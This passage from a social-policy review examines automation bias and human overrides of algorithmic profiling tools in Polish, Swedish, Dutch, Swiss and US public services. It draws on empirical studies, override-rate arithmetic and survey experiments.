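In *How Context Matters*, published in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses the Polish case to argue for a broader account of why officials fail to correct automated systems. Earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limitations that lead people to rely too much on a machine. Sztandar-Sztanderska combines several methods, draws on research into street-level officials and human–computer interaction, and identifies four groups of factors that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and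 technology.

Most of the Polish evidence fits under these headings. The examples below are illustrations, and several would fit in more than one row.

| Group of factors | Examples from the Polish job centres |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry gave counsellors the final say but also wanted uniform decisions; the law tied each profile to a fixed list of help |
| Organisation | Heavy caseloads, supervisors' expectations, shared offices, bonuses for job-centre results |
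| Professionalism | Training in interviewing, confidence in one's own judgement, a sense of who is responsible for the decision |
| Technology | The typed reason, the green warning, fixed lists of answers |

The policy row matters because a counsellor could follow the tool out of obedience. The ministry called the tool advisory, but in 2015 it also welcomed how the algorithm's prompts had reduced variation between employees' decisions. A counsellor who noticed this might reasonably conclude that the ministry preferred her to accept the result. Managers had to interpret the same mixed message, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) treat them as intermediaries between the ministry's policy and the counsellors.

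People can evidently defer to a machine without any pressure from an employer, as a purely cognitive account holds. The students in Skitka's flight experiment did not have to type reasons for disagreeing with the computer and had no bonuses to lose, yet they followed most of its false instructions.

The Polish findings are hard to explain by trust alone, however. Counsellors were critical of the algorithm and still reluctant to overrule it. Practice also varied between offices, although all of them had the same software and worked under the same law. AlgorithmWatch describes job centres where the computer made the final decision, others where its result was one part of a wider assessment, and some cases where staff adjusted the decision to suit the jobseeker's expectations. It is hard to see why an ordinary human tendency to trust computers would be so much stronger in one town than in another.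 Differences in management or workload are a more natural explanation, though differences in local clients could also have contributed.

Some later evidence suggests that offices trusted their own judgement. In January 2020, after the government had abolished profiling, Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market. All 317 that replied said they could. This is weak evidence about individual counsellors, since few offices would tell a researcher that they could not do their job without the profiling tool. At least one office had replaced the three profiles with its own letter codes, so staff there must have found some use in the categories.

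A critical attitude does not rule out automation bias either. A counsellor who thinks the questionnaire is foolish can still fail to notice, in a four-minute interview, that its result doesn't fit the jobseeker. To override a result because of general distrust, the counsellor first has to check the individual case, which takes attention. Time pressure is an organisational factor, but it probably works partly through cognition, because people in a hurry rely more on the answer already on the screen. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the 99.4% is due to context and how much to psychology.

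The disagreement matters for policy. Training counsellors to be more sceptical is the obvious response if the problem is mainly how people think, but if it is mainly their working conditions, a sceptical counsellor with four minutes and a nervous supervisor will still accept results. Green (2022) argues that governments should stop treating individual human overseers as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the justification would then need democratic approval.

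Neither the ministry's counts nor the interviews show how much each cause contributed. Counsellors override a profile only when it is wrong, or at least looks wrong, and they notice and decide to act. If 10% of profiles were wrong, and counsellors noticed 30% of the errors and acted on 20% of those, they would change 0.6% of results, almost exactly the ministry's figure. But they would change the same share if only 2% of profiles were wrong, and they noticed 60% of the errors and acted on half of those. In the first case, inattention and reluctance would both be serious problems, while in the second the tool would be fairly accurate and counsellors would be correcting 30% of its mistakes. The ministry's figure also leaves out counsellors who chose the answers to produce a particular profile and so had no need to override it.

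Interviews are better at revealing motives, and without them nobody would know that the warning on the screen bothered people. The research also had a reasonably broad base. An early report on profiling by the digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) used statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. But interviews are likely to understate automation bias, because counsellors can remember deciding that an override wasn't worth the trouble but can't report errors they never noticed. Staff may also find it easier to blame their workload than to admit that they stopped paying attention.

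Comparing offices with and without the warning would have helped, but the ministry gave all of them the same software. Comparing years is not much better. The number of clients per job-centre employee fell by half between 2014 and 2022, so if lack of time was the main cause, overrides should have become more common. The rise from 0.58% to something below 4% may reflect this, but it may equally reflect the end of the first rush, counsellors' growing familiarity with the software, or the 2015 recalibration of the tool, which changed the results they had to judge.

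## How to detect over-reliance, and what experiments on officials found

How much a low override rate reveals depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that counsellors override, and *f* the share of right ones that they override by mistake. Then

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Polish counsellors overrode 0.58% of profiles. If 20% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors would have caught only 2.9% of the errors (0.58 ÷ 20), even if every override corrected one. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same override rate could be close to ideal, because counsellors could have corrected every error and made hardly any unnecessary changes. The Polish tool was probably wrong more often than that, but nobody measured its error rate.

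A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and counsellors override half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. Their override rate is 14%, which looks healthily independent. But in every 100 cases they correct five errors and introduce nine new ones, so the service would have done better to let the tool decide. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if

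*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

To improve on a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, counsellors must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely, so a more accurate tool is harder to improve on.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Final decisions that are wrong |
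|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.58% | 19.4% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.08% | 0.58% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 21.2% |

The numbers in the table are hypothetical. In the last row, counsellors override at the same rate as in the row above but at random, and more than a fifth of the final decisions are wrong. In all four rows, overriding a wrong recommendation is assumed to produce the right decision, but with three profiles to choose from, a counsellor could replace one wrong profile with another.

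### Looking for the errors that counsellors accepted

A service could estimate *e*, *h* and *f* by reviewing old cases, as long as it reviewed accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose counsellors overrode 58 of 10,000 recommendations. Experienced reviewers check all 58 and conclude that 40 corrected an error. They also check a random 500 of the accepted recommendations and judge 50 wrong. At that 10% rate, about 994 of the 9,942 accepted recommendations were probably wrong. The counsellors therefore corrected 40 of roughly 1,034 errors, or 3.9%, and overrode 0.2% of the correct recommendations.

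The reviewers would have to decide each case before seeing the tool's result, or they might defer to it too. They would also need to know what the jobseeker said in the interview, which a brief record may not contain.

If *h* is low, counsellors are relying on the tool too much, but automation bias is only one possible reason. Perhaps nothing in the interview pointed to the error, or the counsellor saw it and thought a correction wasn't worth the effort. She might also have made the same mistake without a computer. Skitka's flight experiment tested this last possibility by including students who had no aid, and they missed far fewer of the same events than students who had one.

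Job centres rarely have a comparison group like that. But occasionally a tool malfunctions, and somebody later works out what its output should have been.

### The child-protection hotline with a faulty score

This happened at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that summarises hundreds of items of administrative data as a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The call worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

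If a child's score for removal from the home was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation. The call worker could still decide against investigating but needed a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but others were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the one each call worker had seen with the one the tool should have shown. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 cases in which the call worker had a real decision to make.

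The call workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but chose different cases. Among cases that the correctly calculated score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They and their supervisors also rejected about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations. They investigated 66% of the cases it marked as mandatory, and 57% of the cases it marked that way by mistake.

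The scores that were too low provide clearer evidence. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Had they looked only at the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at about the same rate. Their concerns were generally justified, as social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

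Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later revised the paper, using regressions that allowed for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. They also found that certain kinds of case were more likely to get a wrong score, and that cases with scores that were too low tended to be riskier than others with the same true score. Call workers may therefore have been responding to worrying facts that neither version of the score captured, without noticing that the score was wrong. That still counts against automation bias, since they were using other information and not just following the tool.

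The revised paper's results are less reassuring about the false "mandatory" marks, of which there were only 41. Call workers seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without the mark, and the investigations seemed less likely to find a reason to help the family. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but they describe both as a hint of automation bias. With 41 cases, the margin of error around a figure such as 57% is about 15 percentage points either way, so the first paper's gap between 57% and 66% is weak evidence that call workers could recognise a false mark.

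The mark also combined a recommendation with a procedural obstacle, so a call worker who investigated a case with a false mark may have trusted the computer or preferred not to explain herself to a supervisor. The typed reason in the Polish software creates the same ambiguity.

Human judgement had another benefit in Allegheny County. After the tool's introduction, call workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the tool alone had chosen the same number of cases, the shares would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of nine. Call workers followed the score equally readily for both groups, but they also considered other factors.

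Conditions at the hotline favoured independent judgement. The call workers had heard the call themselves and had time to look up the original records. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they couldn't test this because they had no second hotline with worse conditions. They also wonder whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

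### When the tool is the better judge

Overriding a recommendation helps the jobseeker only if the counsellor's own choice is better. Lechner and Smith (2007), in *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, examined this for Swiss counsellors who chose among several kinds of programme for unemployed people in 1998. The economists used administrative records to estimate how each programme affected different people's chances of having a job afterwards, then compared the counsellors' choices with random assignment and with a statistical rule based on each person's characteristics.

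The counsellors' choices led to about the same employment rate as random assignment. The statistical rule led to a substantially higher rate, even when limited to the number of places available on each programme.

Counsellors have good reason to defer to a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose the tool picks the wrong programme for 20% of clients and a counsellor working alone does so for 35%. Her error rate would be 20% if she always followed the tool, but 35% if she overrode it whenever she disagreed. She should therefore accept many recommendations that look wrong to her, unless she has relevant information about the client that the tool lacks. Her override rate would then be low, but her agreement would be justified.

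The Swiss result does not necessarily mean that counsellors have poor judgement. Lechner and Smith suggest that they may have lacked the skill to pick the best programme, but may also have had goals other than employment or had to fill federal quotas for participation. A counsellor who gives a training place to the person who needs it most, rather than the person whose chances of finding work it would raise most, looks ineffective by this measure.

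The comparison also relies on the records containing everything that affected both the counsellor's choice and the client's prospects. If counsellors sent people with unrecorded difficulties to particular programmes, those programmes would look less effective than they were. *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs* (Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw, 2019) points out this limitation and avoids it with a field experiment in Amsterdam.

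Their experiment covered new welfare claimants whom the city expected to find work within six months. Welfare offices assigned claimants to counsellors at random, and the counsellors worked under one of five policies that changed every three months. Three policies required them to use a particular kind of help wherever possible: matching people directly to vacancies, an eight-week job-search course, or regular counselling. Under the fourth they were to give no help, and under the fifth they could choose freely.

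Matching people to vacancies improved their results, while the job-search course mostly worsened them. Yet counsellors did not switch to the more effective programme, even after trying the alternatives and learning how well each worked. They had good conditions for using their judgement, with limited caseloads and two contacts a month with each client, and almost all had a degree. Bolhaar and colleagues conclude that not all counsellors make the best use of their discretion. They also mention a Swiss pilot in which counsellors ignored the predictions they received from a statistical system.

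Averages like these may hide some very good counsellors. Ziegler (2025), in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, studied Austrian offices that assign jobseekers to counsellors by month of birth, so counsellors can't choose the easiest clients. He found that counsellors differ in how much they help people find work. Some of the difference could come from encouragement or contacts with employers, so it doesn't prove that the better counsellors would know when to overrule a tool.

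The Swiss comparison also doesn't justify deferring to every tool. Lechner and Smith's rule used estimates of how each programme would affect each person. The Polish score contained no such estimates, so a Polish counsellor had much less reason to assume that the tool's result was better than their own judgement.

### Three Dutch experiments

In an experiment, researchers can control what advice people get and what evidence contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three such experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants were asked to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so participants had to choose whose contract to end.

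For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm and told others that it came from human consultants. Both groups read that the predictions were 95% accurate.

The three scores were always 4, 6 and 8, and the three evaluations were positive, mixed and negative. The teacher with a score of 4 always had a mixed or positive evaluation, so participants who ended her contract were following the score against the written evidence. If people have a special tendency to trust machines, more of them should do this when the score comes from an algorithm.

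The first experiment had 605 participants from the general public, a reasonable group to use because ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards. The second had 904 participants and the third had 1,345, all civil servants. The table gives the share who followed the score.

| Experiment | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
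| 1. Public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 2. Public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 3. Civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants were more willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. The first two experiments showed no clear difference, and in the third the civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias.

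Nearly nine in ten participants rejected the score whatever its source, whereas most of Skitka's students had followed the software's advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people trust aviation software because they have long experience of it working well, while most participants in their study had little experience of algorithms in government.

The results don't rule out a modest effect. Pooling the first two experiments gives an odds ratio of 1.07, with a confidence interval that reaches 1.48. At that upper limit, about 15% of people would follow an algorithm, compared with 10.5% who would follow an expert.

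Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were also testing something narrower than over-reliance. A counsellor who accepts any official-looking score, whether from a person or a machine, relies on advice too much but wouldn't show automation bias in a comparison between the two. That counsellor would let just as many errors through.

Participants who rejected the score were not necessarily right. They had read that it was 95% accurate, but had not been told how accurate the personnel officer was. Someone who believed the 95% figure might sensibly have followed the score. The experiments therefore show which of two conflicting sources people preferred, but not how often they corrected a mistake.

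### Selective adherence

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it matches a stereotype or an earlier belief. As a reason to expect it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky courts, which found that judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. In a job centre, a counsellor might question the tool when it puts a well-spoken graduate in the low-support group but accept the same result for an immigrant, and a low override rate could hide this pattern.

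To test for it, the researchers varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch name and half saw "El Amrani", a common Moroccan surname. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% followed it against the teacher with the Dutch name, a difference of about a dozen people out of 792. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.40. The result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), which counts only effects in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance, but the evidence is not strong.

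Most of the difference came from the participants with human advice. When experts had supplied the score, 12.9% followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. When an algorithm had supplied it, the shares were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that algorithms made selective adherence worse. They had expected this effect because a computer's apparent neutrality might give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. The experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm, but it doesn't show that algorithms protect people from prejudice either, because the two gaps are not significantly different.

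Another interpretation is possible, because only the teacher with the lowest score ever had a Moroccan name. Participants prejudiced against her might have ended her contract whatever her score was. To separate this from prejudice in the use of advice, the researchers would have needed a version in which a teacher with a Moroccan name had a good score.

The civil servants in the third experiment did the opposite, following the score less often against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%). The odds ratio was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.91).

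### Was it the benefits scandal?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both surprises in the third experiment to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm to choose benefit claims for closer checking, partly on the basis of nationality. Officials checked the selected claims by hand, but the data protection authority found their investigations discriminatory too. The authorities wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

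In the survey, 63% of participants said they knew of public bodies using algorithms. When asked for an example, 33% of all participants mentioned the scandal.

If the scandal made people distrust algorithms, those who hadn't heard of governments using them should show less distrust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that among the 498 civil servants who were unfamiliar with such uses, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, which is not a significant difference. If these 498 people were split evenly between the two kinds of advice, the published percentages imply that about 3.5% of the other participants followed the algorithm and 8.5% followed the experts. The gap is larger among these informed participants, as we would expect if the scandal caused the distrust.

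This is still weak support, because only about 15 of the informed participants followed the algorithm, too few to show that the two groups really differed. Familiarity was also not randomly assigned. People who know about government algorithms may work with them, or may have distrusted them before the scandal.

The scandal is a less secure explanation for the result about names. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two others. One is that professional training may make civil servants less prejudiced than the public, but that would predict equal treatment, and these civil servants favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The other is that they wanted to appear unprejudiced, which is plausible because a government-owned organisation ran the panel. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a sincere reaction to the scandal is more likely. But the scandal would also have made people keener to give the acceptable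 answer, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A survey also can't show whether the same officials treated anyone differently at work.

The third experiment differed from the second in other ways too. Its participants were older, with an average age of 55, and fewer than three in ten were women. They all saw the version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the most favourable written evaluation, which made the score easier to reject. A survey of the same civil servants before the scandal would have allowed a proper comparison, but the researchers could not have known they would need one.

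### Professionals with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report a more recent experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service. They asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

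Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions were less biased by gender when the advice came from the fair system, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab, which ran the project, has described this result in two different ways. In an early account, it wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). The next year, it emphasised that people were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and that oversight might even perpetuate discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

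Both descriptions can be right. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, someone who never looked at the recommendation would still agree with it about half the time. If the professionals followed the advice in 10% of decisions and made the other 90% independently, agreement would be 10% + 45% = 55%. On that assumption, they mostly ignored the system, and they ignored good and bad advice equally.

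In the override formula, *h* and *f* were both roughly 45%. This is an approximation, because a discriminatory system doesn't give bad advice about every applicant. Although these professionals rejected advice about 78 times as often as Polish counsellors changed profiles, this did not make them an effective check on a biased system. An employment service that tried to raise its override rate could get the same result.

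Part of the reason may be that the participants were not trying to detect discrimination. The researchers interviewed some of them afterwards and found that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override an AI system. A bank employee who thinks her job is to avoid bad loans will check whether the applicant can repay, but may not notice that the system treats women more harshly. She would usually need to compare many decisions to notice this, since each one can look reasonable on its own.

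### What survey experiments leave out

The Dutch participants had all the evidence in front of them. The written evaluation that contradicted the score was in the same table and could be easily read. A counsellor usually has to find contrary evidence by asking questions, which the jobseeker may be reluctant to answer. The Dutch experiments could therefore detect what Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of automation bias, but could hardly detect the weak form, in which people never look at the evidence. The weak form seems more likely in a job centre where interviews take four minutes.

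The first two Dutch experiments also excluded anyone who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes or failed an attention check. This is normal practice because careless answers make survey data worse, but it removes people who decide in a hurry, as counsellors with heavy caseloads do every day. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on automated advice.

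Survey participants also have no supervisor, and having one could either increase or reduce automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. That effect is plausible where a supervisor might ask about any decision, but not where, as in Poland, only overrides stand out.

Repetition may be the most important difference between the Dutch experiment and a counsellor's work. Each Dutch participant made one choice, using a score they had never seen before, whereas a counsellor sees the same tool's recommendations for years. Suppose the tool is wrong in one case out of 20, a proper check takes five minutes, and the counsellor sees ten people a day. Checking everyone would take her 50 minutes a day, and she would find one error every two days on average. The other 19 of every 20 checks would confirm the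 tool's recommendation, so it would be natural to start skipping some. Skitka's students may have become less vigilant in little more than an hour.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this and warn that it is too soon to dismiss concerns about deference. They expect officials to trust algorithms more as they gain experience with good ones, and they call for experiments in which people use the same system repeatedly. Researchers running these experiments would also have to decide how much to tell participants about their mistakes, since a counsellor who wrongly accepts a low-support profile may never hear what happened to the person.

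## Sweden: departures from the recommendation and their results

Swedish counsellors have worked with statistical profiling tools since 2012, and they override the recommendations far more often than Polish counsellors did. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) puts the override rate at 13.5% in 2022, compared with 0.58% in the Polish ministry's early count. By Rambjer's estimates, the overrides seem to have slightly reduced jobseekers' chances of finding work on average, at least in the first six months.

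### The 2012 tool and experienced counsellors

Before 2012, the help a Swedish jobseeker could get depended mainly on how long they had been out of work. The government then allowed counsellors to offer programmes from the first day to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, and the employment service introduced a tool to identify them.

Assadi and Lundin (2015), in *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, describe how the tool worked. The counsellor filled in a web questionnaire with each new jobseeker, covering factors including age, education, country of birth and earlier unemployment. A statistical model estimated the risk of long-term unemployment and returned a grade from 1 to 4. A 1 was a strong recommendation against extra help and a 4 was a clear signal that the person probably needed it, but 2 and 3 were vaguer.

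The service told counsellors to consider the recommendation carefully and to use their professional judgement. As in Poland, a counsellor who decided against the recommendation had to explain why in writing. Of the 115 local managers who answered a survey, 82% thought it fairly or very important that their staff generally follow the tool.

Many counsellors said they often departed from the tool's recommendation. In late 2013, Assadi and Lundin surveyed a random sample of 3,000 counsellors, of whom 1,970 replied. About 1,500 used the tool in their work and gave usable answers. Of these, 69% said they used it always or almost always, but 36% said their decision matched the recommendation in fewer than half of their cases. These answers don't give an override rate, because they rely on memory and it is unclear what counts as following a recommendation of 2 or 3. They do suggest that requiring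 a written reason for departures isn't enough on its own to make counsellors defer.

Experienced counsellors relied on the tool less. About 73% of those with up to five years in the job used it always or almost always, compared with about 64% of those with more than 25 years. After allowing for age, sex, education, attitudes and office, Assadi and Lundin found that each extra year of experience reduced the probability of using the tool this regularly by about half a percentage point. The probabilities of considering the recommendation carefully and of following it in more than half of cases fell by about the same amount. On each measure, a counsellor with 20 years' experience was therefore around ten points below a newcomer. Regular use declined faster among men, by 1.1 points a year compared with 0.4 among women, and Assadi and Lundin couldn't explain the difference.

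They also interviewed 23 counsellors at seven offices. The senior ones said they had met so many jobseekers that they could assess a new one quickly without the tool. One newcomer said that if she thought someone needed early help but had nothing to back that up, she would go along with the tool's "no". Another newcomer liked having something to lean on because a colleague might have judged the same case differently. Both were using the recommendation partly as protection.

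The survey compared different counsellors at one point in time, so it can't show that experience changed anyone. Counsellors who stay for 20 years may have been more confident from the start. When Assadi and Lundin left out staff hired after the tool arrived, two of the three relationships with experience were no longer statistically significant. The study also measured confidence rather than skill, so it doesn't show whether the senior counsellors who ignored the tool were right to do so.

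### Prepare and Match

Under a political agreement in 2019, private providers took over most job-search help, and counsellors were left mainly with deciding who should get it. The government also ordered a new statistical tool to make those decisions more consistent and accurate. Counsellors came to use the tool in deciding who could enter Prepare and Match, a programme launched in 2020 and extended nationwide in 2021, in which jobseekers choose a provider that offers them guidance or training.

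*Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) lists three possible recommendations. A person "too near the job market" should search for work alone, using digital services. A person "too far away" needs further investigation and more intensive support. Anyone in between is suitable for Prepare and Match.

The first version of the tool used a neural network, a type of model that is very hard to interpret. The employment service trained it on 1.1 million records collected over ten years. It used 26 pieces of information, including age, education, past unemployment and conditions in the jobseeker's postal area, to estimate the person's chance of finding a job within six months. A separate rule then combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed. Under one set of thresholds, someone with a 50% chance who had been out of work for 500 days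 would qualify for Prepare and Match, while someone with a 40% chance who had been out of work for two weeks would be classed as "too near".

The service adjusted these thresholds to fit its resources and its targets for participant numbers. A jobseeker's recommendation could therefore change even when nothing about the jobseeker had changed, as happened in Poland when the ministry recalibrated its profiles.

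Counsellors formally made the decision, but their instructions were stricter than in 2012. They were now to follow the recommendation by default, and they had more freedom to depart from it in one direction than in the other. Rambjer describes these rules as they stood in 2022 and calls the help from private providers "job search assistance".

| The tool recommended | The counsellor preferred | What the counsellor needed |
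|---|---|---|
| Searching alone, or intensive support | Job-search assistance | Approval from a special committee |
| Job-search assistance | Searching alone, or intensive support | A recorded reason, against strong advice not to depart |
| Searching alone | Intensive support | Nothing further |
| Intensive support | Searching alone | Nothing further |

The committee made it hardest to add people to the private providers' programme, presumably because the service wanted to control how many it paid for. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman (2024) cites interviews in which some counsellors said they were reluctant to ask for an exception because the committee rarely granted one.

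In April 2023 the service introduced a new model and dropped the approval requirement, so counsellors could override any recommendation in any direction. The service reported that the new model classified 74.9% of outcomes correctly, up from 68%.

### What jobseekers were told

In 2022, the employment service told jobseekers on its website that it used "a statistical assessment support tool" to assess how quickly they could get a job and what support they needed, and listed the 26 types of information used in the assessment. "Support" was a fair description of the counsellor's formal position and of the cases in which the counsellor could depart freely from the tool's recommendation, but a poor one of access to Prepare and Match, where counsellors were instructed to follow the tool and needed a committee's permission to let in someone it had turned down. The website also omitted the adjustable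 thresholds.

The decision letters were more misleading. The software generated the explanation in each letter from a template, and the service told counsellors not to change the wording. But the letters carried a counsellor's signature and explained what "we" had assessed, so a reader would naturally think the counsellor had written the explanation. The model only estimated the chance of finding a job and did not compare the effects of different kinds of help, yet a letter of acceptance told the jobseeker that a Prepare and Match provider would give them "the best help". Jobseekers the service turned down got a written explanation only if they asked for one.

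Berman based these conclusions on the language of the letters and did not test how jobseekers understood them. Still, a jobseeker who wanted to ask a counsellor to depart from the tool's recommendation would have learned little from the letter about how to make the case.

### Could counsellors tell when to disagree?

Counsellors saw the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten factors that had supposedly mattered most. (Rambjer dates this list to the 2023 version, but Berman and colleagues describe it as part of the first version.) Jobseekers saw only the top four. Counsellors did not see the underlying score, so someone who had narrowly missed a threshold looked the same to them as someone far from it.

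The list named each factor without showing whether it had raised or lowered the person's chances. It also put the length of unemployment first in every case, even when another factor had more influence on the result. The software ranked the remaining factors with a method called LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the neural network for cases similar to the one on the screen. Each factor's influence in the simple model serves as an estimate of its influence in the network. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and similar methods often identify different factors as the most important.

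Even a perfect ranking of factors could mislead, because it explained the estimated job chance and not the final recommendation. In Berman's example, a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has a 40% chance of finding work. The tool places him "too near the job market" because he has only just become unemployed. His age may have lowered his estimated chance considerably, so it is listed as an important factor. A counsellor might then conclude that being 50 helped to place him near the job market. Counsellors told evaluators that they sometimes couldn't work out what had been decisive.

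The accuracy figures that Berman and colleagues collected would have given counsellors some idea of when to be cautious. The service counted a recommendation to search alone as correct if the person had a job six months later, and a recommendation for either kind of support as correct if the person was still unemployed then. The figures in the last column below are the researchers' own rough estimates, because the service had not saved the original data.

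| Group | Correct | Correct by chance | Share of those who found work whom the tool had marked as needing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68% | 57% | Not estimated |
| People with disabilities | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| People without disabilities | 64% | 52% | 28% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 48% | 20% |
| Born abroad | 73% | 67% | 48% |

The tool barely beat chance for people with disabilities, although it seems most accurate for that group. It marked most of them as needing support, and most were still unemployed six months later. But it had also marked about four in five of those who had found work by then. A counsellor meeting a disabled jobseeker with good prospects therefore had reason to doubt the recommendation, but she could not have learned this from the list of factors.

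A rule that marked every jobseeker as needing support would have been right 82% of the time, compared with the tool's 68%, because most people in the data were still unemployed after six months. The service couldn't afford to support everyone, so some of the cases counted as errors were people who were predicted to struggle but fell outside the programme's thresholds. A counsellor who thought such a person needed help might have agreed with the prediction and disagreed only with the threshold.

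It is less clear that counsellors had better information than the model. The Swedish service tested whether adding their ratings of a jobseeker's motivation, social skills and work skills would improve a simpler statistical model, and it did not. This casts doubt on the Austrian employment service's hope that counsellors would make up for the lack of such information in its own tool. But the test did not examine the decisions counsellors made when they had a recommendation, and Berman and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

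Jobseekers themselves may know more. When the Danish service trained a model on administrative records and jobseekers' answers to questions, their own estimate of how long they would be unemployed was the best predictor. The Swedish network did not use such an estimate. Rambjer's list of the standard questions for jobseekers includes whether they expect to find a job or start studying within three months, so an attentive counsellor could have learned something useful that the tool didn't use.

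The service could also have given clearer explanations without losing accuracy. In its own tests, under the same limits on the number of places, a linear model was right 66% of the time and a small decision tree combined with six linear models 74%. With a linear model, the screen could have shown exactly how much each factor raised or lowered the score. Nobody has shown that Swedish counsellors would have made better decisions with such a screen.

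### Whom counsellors moved

Rambjer studied decisions about people who became unemployed in 2022 and had a remote meeting with a counsellor at one of the service's central offices. The main sample contains 130,705 decisions by 892 counsellors. It leaves out people under 25, some of the long-term unemployed, and people who needed a local office, for instance because they had no electronic ID or needed a translator. The remaining jobseekers had better prospects than the unemployed as a whole.

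This table gives the recommendations and outcomes for a slightly larger version of the sample.

| The tool recommended | Searched alone | Job-search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job-search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Rambjer counts an override when a counsellor moves someone between searching alone and any kind of programme. On that definition, counsellors overrode 9% of the recommendations to search alone and 54% of the recommendations for a programme. The tool recommended searching alone much more often, so more people were moved into a programme (10,953) than out of one (6,832). Nobody was moved into job-search assistance against the recommendation, which suggests that the approval requirement worked as a ban.

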